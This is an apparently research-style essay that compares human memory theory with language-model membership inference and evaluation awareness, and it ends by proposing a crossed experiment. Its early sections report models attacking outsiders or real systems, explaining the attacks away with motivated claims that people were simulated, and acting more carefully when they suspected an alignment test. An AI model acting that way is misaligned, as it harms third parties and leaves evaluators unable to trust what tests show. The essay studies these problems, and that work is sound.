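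Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect. Also, the maintainer was real, so "simulated" was the only wrong conclusion available. A replay with a maintainer who really was part of the exercise would show whether the model also makes the opposite error.

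A model can also mistake reality for a test because it was told that it was in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A model that trusted its instructions would have started with a false belief, even if it was good at recognizing tests.

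### Safer models or more suspicious ones

To see how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 newly written scenarios, all simulated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. In its reasoning, it raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment (whether it would respect its limits) in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it named alignment in 45%. Every run was a test of alignment, so both figures are hit rates, and the hit rate depends heavily on whether the model is asked.

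Three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, delivered an attack in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. They may have become safer or better at recognizing tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. It would help to know the false-alarm rate, which is how often the models suspect a test during real work. If they voiced the same suspicion just as often in real work, they would presumably behave just as carefully there, and the low attack rate would be more reassuring. If they voiced it only in tests, the low rate would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

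A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but it may see no harm in an attack if it thinks nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver an attack in 32%. They were fabricated, so the attacks might overstate what the model would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had made the same kind of statement about a real person, and such statements also occur in real work, as OpenAI's 0.76% figure shows. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

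## Where the comparison with human memory holds and where it fails

Signal detection theory describes an observer who receives evidence, compares it with a criterion and gives an answer. In a recognition experiment, the participant is the observer. In membership inference, the model only supplies the evidence, and an outside auditor sets the criterion and gives the answer. When a model judges whether it is being tested, it is the observer. *d'* and *c* therefore mean different things in membership inference and in evaluation awareness.

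### Two different observers

An auditor sets the criterion as a matter of policy, usually by picking a threshold that controls the false-positive rate, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes. Moving the threshold changes the number of accusations but gives no information about the model. Even the auditor's *d'* depends partly on the choice of score. For the MMLU questions that Wei and colleagues inserted 16 times, the loss had an AUROC of 0.857, and Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, had 0.943. Assuming equal variances, those values correspond to a *d'* of 1.5 and 2.2 for the same model and questions. A low *d'* may therefore mean that the auditor chose a poor score, not that the model remembers little.

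When the model is the observer, we also want to know its criterion, because it affects how often the model will mistake ordinary users for testers. But the criterion also depends on the prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models, before and after their training as assistants, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. On average, *c* moved by 1.19 and *d'* by only 0.14. Reversing the order of the two answer options moved *c* by 0.78.

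The models also adjusted poorly to the stated share. Raising it from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal observer's log-odds would rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After assistant training, five of the six models overreacted, with rises of 3.67 to 10.93. If judgements about tests work the same way, telling a model that tests are rare could barely change its judgement or change it far too much.

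A model's answers can also be less accurate than its internal information would allow. On short chat messages, linear probes in Laubrock's experiment had a median *d'* of 1.35, while the answers of Gemma 3 12B had a *d'* of −0.81 after assistant training. A negative *d'* means that the model was more inclined to answer "AI" for human texts than for AI texts, which a bias towards one answer can't explain. A classifier that only counted words reached 1.73, so the probes' success doesn't require any special self-knowledge. Psychologists usually have to infer memory strength from people's answers, but researchers can measure a language model's internal signal separately from its answers. They should measure both, because a poor answer doesn't show that the signal is missing.

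The test must also be hard enough to separate sensitivity from the criterion. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether they had generated a word pair themselves or received it. They recognised almost all of their own pairs, so *z*(*H*) was about 2.75 for every model. With *z*(*H*) fixed, *c* equals *d'*/2 − 2.75, so either number can be calculated from the other. A model could raise its *d'* by becoming less ready to claim pairs as its own. The same problem would arise in a study of evaluation awareness if every test were obvious.

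Finally, the auditor makes the source error in contamination, while the model makes it in evaluation awareness. An auditor who sees a low loss on the pencil problem may wrongly conclude that the benchmark's files leaked, and better controls might prevent that error. Mythos 5 mistook a real software maintainer for part of an exercise, and better statistics on the evaluator's side would not have stopped the attack.

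### What psychology adds to statistics

The best argument for borrowing the theory is that researchers keep making mistakes it could help them avoid. WikiMIA used lures from a different period, and developers still publish rates of test awareness without false-alarm rates. The theory also leads us to expect recognition without recall, and researchers have found it. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data four times, an eight-billion-parameter model's loss distinguished them from unseen passages, but verbatim completion showed no difference until the passages were inserted 16 times.

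Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in frontier models' knowledge of share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither confirm nor produce the right value. With more coverage they could confirm it, and with still more they could also produce it.

The argument against the comparison is that statisticians already had most of the ideas it offers. Carlini and colleagues based LiRA on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem that the best test at a given false-positive rate is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. They justify their focus on low false-positive rates by citing standard practice in computer security. The demand for proper lures is also ordinary experimental control.

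Recognition without recall can also be explained without psychology. Davidson and colleagues point out that a yes/no answer is a choice between a few tokens, whereas a generated answer can go wrong at every step.

"Recollection" may also be just a new name for extraction. Prashanth and colleagues divide memorisation into recitation, reconstruction and recollection. They defend this division by showing that separate statistical models for each category predict memorisation better than a single model does, and better than three models whose categories came from an automated search. This is good evidence that the causes of extraction differ between categories, but not that a language model recollects anything in the psychologists' sense.

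For membership inference, signal detection theory mostly renames methods that statisticians already had. It adds more to the study of evaluation awareness, where the observer has its own criterion. Source monitoring theory also adds to the statistical idea of a confounder by predicting that rewording a question can reduce errors if the observer has the relevant information.

### REM's odds and LiRA's ratio

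REM, Shiffrin and Steyvers's model of human recognition, is a lot like LiRA. REM averages the likelihood ratios of all the traces in memory, while LiRA calculates a single ratio from the target model's loss. Both correct for items that would look familiar even if they were new. With equal numbers of old and new items, a cutoff of 1 minimises mistakes for both, but either can use a different one. *Criterion shifts change the pattern of output interference* describes REM with an adjustable criterion, and an auditor using LiRA would normally require a ratio well above 1 before alleging contamination.

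But REM's correction depends on how common each feature is in the world, which a person could learn from experience, whereas LiRA's depends on the losses of other models that never trained on the text. The target model has no access to those losses, or to what its own loss would have been without the text. The odds in REM correspond to a person's feeling of familiarity, but only the auditor can calculate the LiRA ratio, so LiRA's success is not evidence that a language model has a sense of familiarity.

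In REM, the other items in memory also compete during the test. In the worked example, the studied word had ratios of 10.58 and 0.18 for the two traces, and odds of 5.38. If memory held 11 more traces that matched as poorly as the second, the odds would fall to 0.98 and the answer would be "new". LiRA has no corresponding term. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger training set, but in LiRA this would appear as closer IN and OUT distributions, not as competition between stored items.

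Repetition works differently too. *Modeling list-strength and spacing effects* (Ensor, Surprenant and Neath, 2019) explains that REM adds repetitions of an item to a single trace. A more complete trace makes it easier to reject other words. In Hubble, repeating one question of a WinoGrande pair had almost the opposite effect, as models did worse on the other question. This test measured accuracy rather than recognition, so the result doesn't directly contradict REM, but it gives no sign that repetition helps a language model distinguish similar items.

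### A lopsided ROC without recollection

Yonelinas's dual-process model predicts a lopsided ROC, so finding one for a membership score might seem to show that the model recollects some texts. Suppose, however, that 20% of the members appeared many times in training and have a *d'* of 3, while the other 80% have a *d'* of 0.1. If *c* is the criterion's distance from the non-members' mean,

$$H = 0.2\,\Phi(3 - c) + 0.8\,\Phi(0.1 - c)$$

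At a false-alarm rate of 1%, *c* is 2.33, and the hit rate is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.013, or 16%. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, *c* is 0.84 and the hit rate is 38%. The ordinary formula gives a *d'* of 1.33 at the first rate and 0.54 at the second.

Yonelinas's equation fits both points exactly, with a recollection probability of 0.14 and a familiarity *d'* of 0.25. An investigator who didn't know the exposure counts could conclude that the model recollects 14% of its training texts, although nothing in the example resembles recollection. The last column below shows the hit rates for an equal-variance model with the same AUROC as the mixture, 0.62:

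| False-alarm rate | Mixture of exposure counts | Dual-process model | One equal-variance strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 16% | 3% |
| 20% | 38% | 38% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% | 66% | 67% |

The first two columns differ most at 0.1%, because the dual-process hit rate can't fall below 14%. An auditor with tens of thousands of non-members could measure that difference, which would be hard to do with a person and a word list. But a hit rate that leveled off wouldn't prove recollection, because the mixture would also level off, at about 20%, if the heavily repeated texts had a *d'* of 6.

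The Hubble models, whose exposure counts are known, are a real case of such a mixture. Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. Spanton and Berry describe an experiment in which people studied some items for one second and others for four. The results seemed to favour recollection, but critics replied that the experiment was meant to test a single broad distribution of strengths, and two study times should instead produce a mixture of two strengths.

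*Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory* acknowledges that the unequal-variance and dual-process models produce very similar curves, so it relies on evidence that the curvature and asymmetry of the ROC can change independently, which a single strength can't explain. *Change detection and repetition detection reflect functionally distinct forms* makes a similar case for visual working memory. In language models, a mixture of exposure counts could also produce these independent changes, because the share of heavily repeated texts can change without any change in how well the model learned them. Researchers who control the training data can control for this by drawing a separate ROC for each exposure count.

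### Traces, overwriting and sources

REM assumes that memory holds a separate trace for each studied word. Nobody has found such a store in a language model, where every training text changes the same weights. Memories of different texts also seem hard to separate. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of making a model forget half of the texts it had seen 256 times, and all three also damaged its memory of the half it was supposed to keep. Better methods might succeed, so this result doesn't rule out separate traces. A language model without them could still be compared with people, since some psychological models, such as TODAM, superimpose all studied items in one composite memory.

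Training also differs from a study list because it repeats some texts many times and then continues with millions of others, which partly overwrite them. This overwriting may be less complete than the work on forgetting suggests. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) correlated the likelihood of training texts with their position in the training order. "Palimpsestic", from the word for a parchment that has been erased and reused, refers to the idea that later texts obscure earlier ones without fully removing them.

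In tests of over 40 models that other developers had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models, the original training order was still detectable, with *p*-values of 10<sup>−8</sup> or less in all but six cases. This shows that the order has a lasting effect on average. It doesn't show that the earliest texts are still recognisable, because higher likelihoods for the latest texts alone could produce the correlation.

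The third difference is that models seem to keep little record of where a text came from. After Davidson and colleagues changed a fact, their models often accepted both the old and the new answer, as if they had no record of which came later. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) present the best evidence against this difference in *Fresh in memory*. They replaced famous people's names with random strings such as "sjdhf" and trained a model with one billion weights on facts about six groups of these people, one group after another. A linear probe distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people not used to train the probe. After extra training on the task, the model itself was about 80% accurate at reporting the stage at which it had learned about a person.

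Some of this record survived when the team trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, though the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. Training on an old group again moved it to the "recent" end of the scale, and so did training on a group for longer. The signal could therefore be closer to a graded strength that usually declines with time than to a date stamp, although the team found that differences in loss or confidence did not fully explain it. A person who judged dates by memory strength alone would also mistake a well-learned old event for a recent one.

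Evidence that a model learned the pencil problem late in training also wouldn't show whether the problem came from the benchmark's files or a forum. But the result does weaken the claim that models contain no information about the source of what they learned. Davidson and colleagues' models may have had some trace of which answer was newer and failed to use it, much as people in source-monitoring experiments sometimes fail to use what they know until someone asks the right question.

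### A crossed experiment

It is still unclear whether a model relies on memory at all when it judges whether it is being tested, because benchmark items usually differ from real requests in three ways at once. The model is more likely to have trained on benchmark items, the items look like test questions, and the people who send them are testing the model. An experiment could vary these three factors independently.

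No published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done part of it. Singh and Wei and colleagues randomised exposure but did not vary purpose. Devbunova crossed format with purpose but did not vary exposure, and used each prompt's source as a stand-in for its purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* varied a prompt's stated purpose while keeping its style, length and topic the same.

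The researchers would write several thousand new problems like the pencil problem and randomly assign each to appear 0, 1, 16 or 64 times in the training data. As in Singh's experiment, a second model would train on the problems withheld from the first, so that each problem served as its own control. Singh trained only one such pair for each combination of model and task, so the new experiment should repeat the training several times to measure how much the results vary between runs. The training format also needs to vary. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and then tested the models with fill-in-the-blank versions. The models did worse on those items than on unseen ones, and more copies lowered their accuracy further.

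The same people should write each problem in two formats, one with lettered options and one as part of an ordinary message. When Devbunova had a language model rewrite real requests as multiple-choice questions, it sometimes added answers. Removing those answers raised the share of questions that the probe classified as tests from 55–70% to about 95%.

The experiment would vary the purpose of the prompts. Evaluators would send half of them to score the model, and people who needed the answers would send the other half. In one condition, the model would see only the problem, so the prompts for the two purposes would be identical and any difference in the results would mean the experiment was faulty. In another, the model would also see the usual context for such a request, like earlier messages or files.

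For every problem, the researchers would record the likelihood of its text, whether the model can complete it, the score of a test-awareness probe, and the model's answer when asked whether it is being tested. They should take these measurements in separate sessions, because asking the model about testing could affect the other results. They should also train the probe on prompts from other sources. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, the probe ranked the messages in the wrong order, with a median *d'* of about −0.5.

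A simple model of the "test" answers is

$$z(P(\text{"test"})) = b_0 + b_E E + b_F F + b_P P$$

where *E* is the amount of exposure, *F* is 1 for benchmark format, and *P* is 1 for a real test. In this model, *b*<sub>P</sub> is the model's *d'* for purpose. Exposure and format reveal nothing about purpose in this experiment, because the researchers assign them at random. Their coefficients therefore act as shifts in the criterion, raising hits and false alarms together.

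Suppose *b*<sub>0</sub> is −1, *b*<sub>F</sub> is 1.5, *b*<sub>P</sub> is 0.5 and exposure has no effect. The model would label as "test" 84% of real tests in benchmark format and 16% of real requests in conversational format. A study comparing only those two groups would report a *d'* of 2.0, three quarters of it from format. The model would also label as "test" 69% of real requests in benchmark format.

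Each explanation of test awareness predicts a different pattern in the "test" answers:

| What the model relies on | More exposure | Benchmark format | Real test, problem alone | Real test, with surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the item | More "test" answers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Format | No effect | More "test" answers | No effect | No effect |
| Surrounding evidence | No effect | No effect | No effect | More "test" answers |

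The probe score should follow the same pattern if the model's answers reflect the signal the probe measures. If the probe responds to real tests and the answers don't, the model has information about purpose that it doesn't use, as with authorship in Laubrock's experiment. A model may also combine several cues, and the coefficients would then show how much each one matters.

Comparing likelihood with completion would test the memory theories. If each problem has a single memory strength, the completion rate should depend only on likelihood, so all the training conditions should fall on one rising curve. If two processes are involved, some conditions could fall off that curve. For instance, 16 copies close together and 16 copies spread through training might give the same likelihood but different completion rates. That result would be evidence against a single strength, but it wouldn't show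 that the model recollects anything about its training.

A test of recollection needs a detail that isn't in the problem. Researchers could put each training copy of a problem in one of two invented files, chosen at random, and later ask the model which file it came from. They would then compare problems the model can complete with problems it can't, matched so that the model assigns them the same probability. If the model named the right file more often for the problems it can complete, completion would be linked to memory of the source, as recollection is in people. If it were at chance for both groups, there would be little reason to call successful completion recollection.
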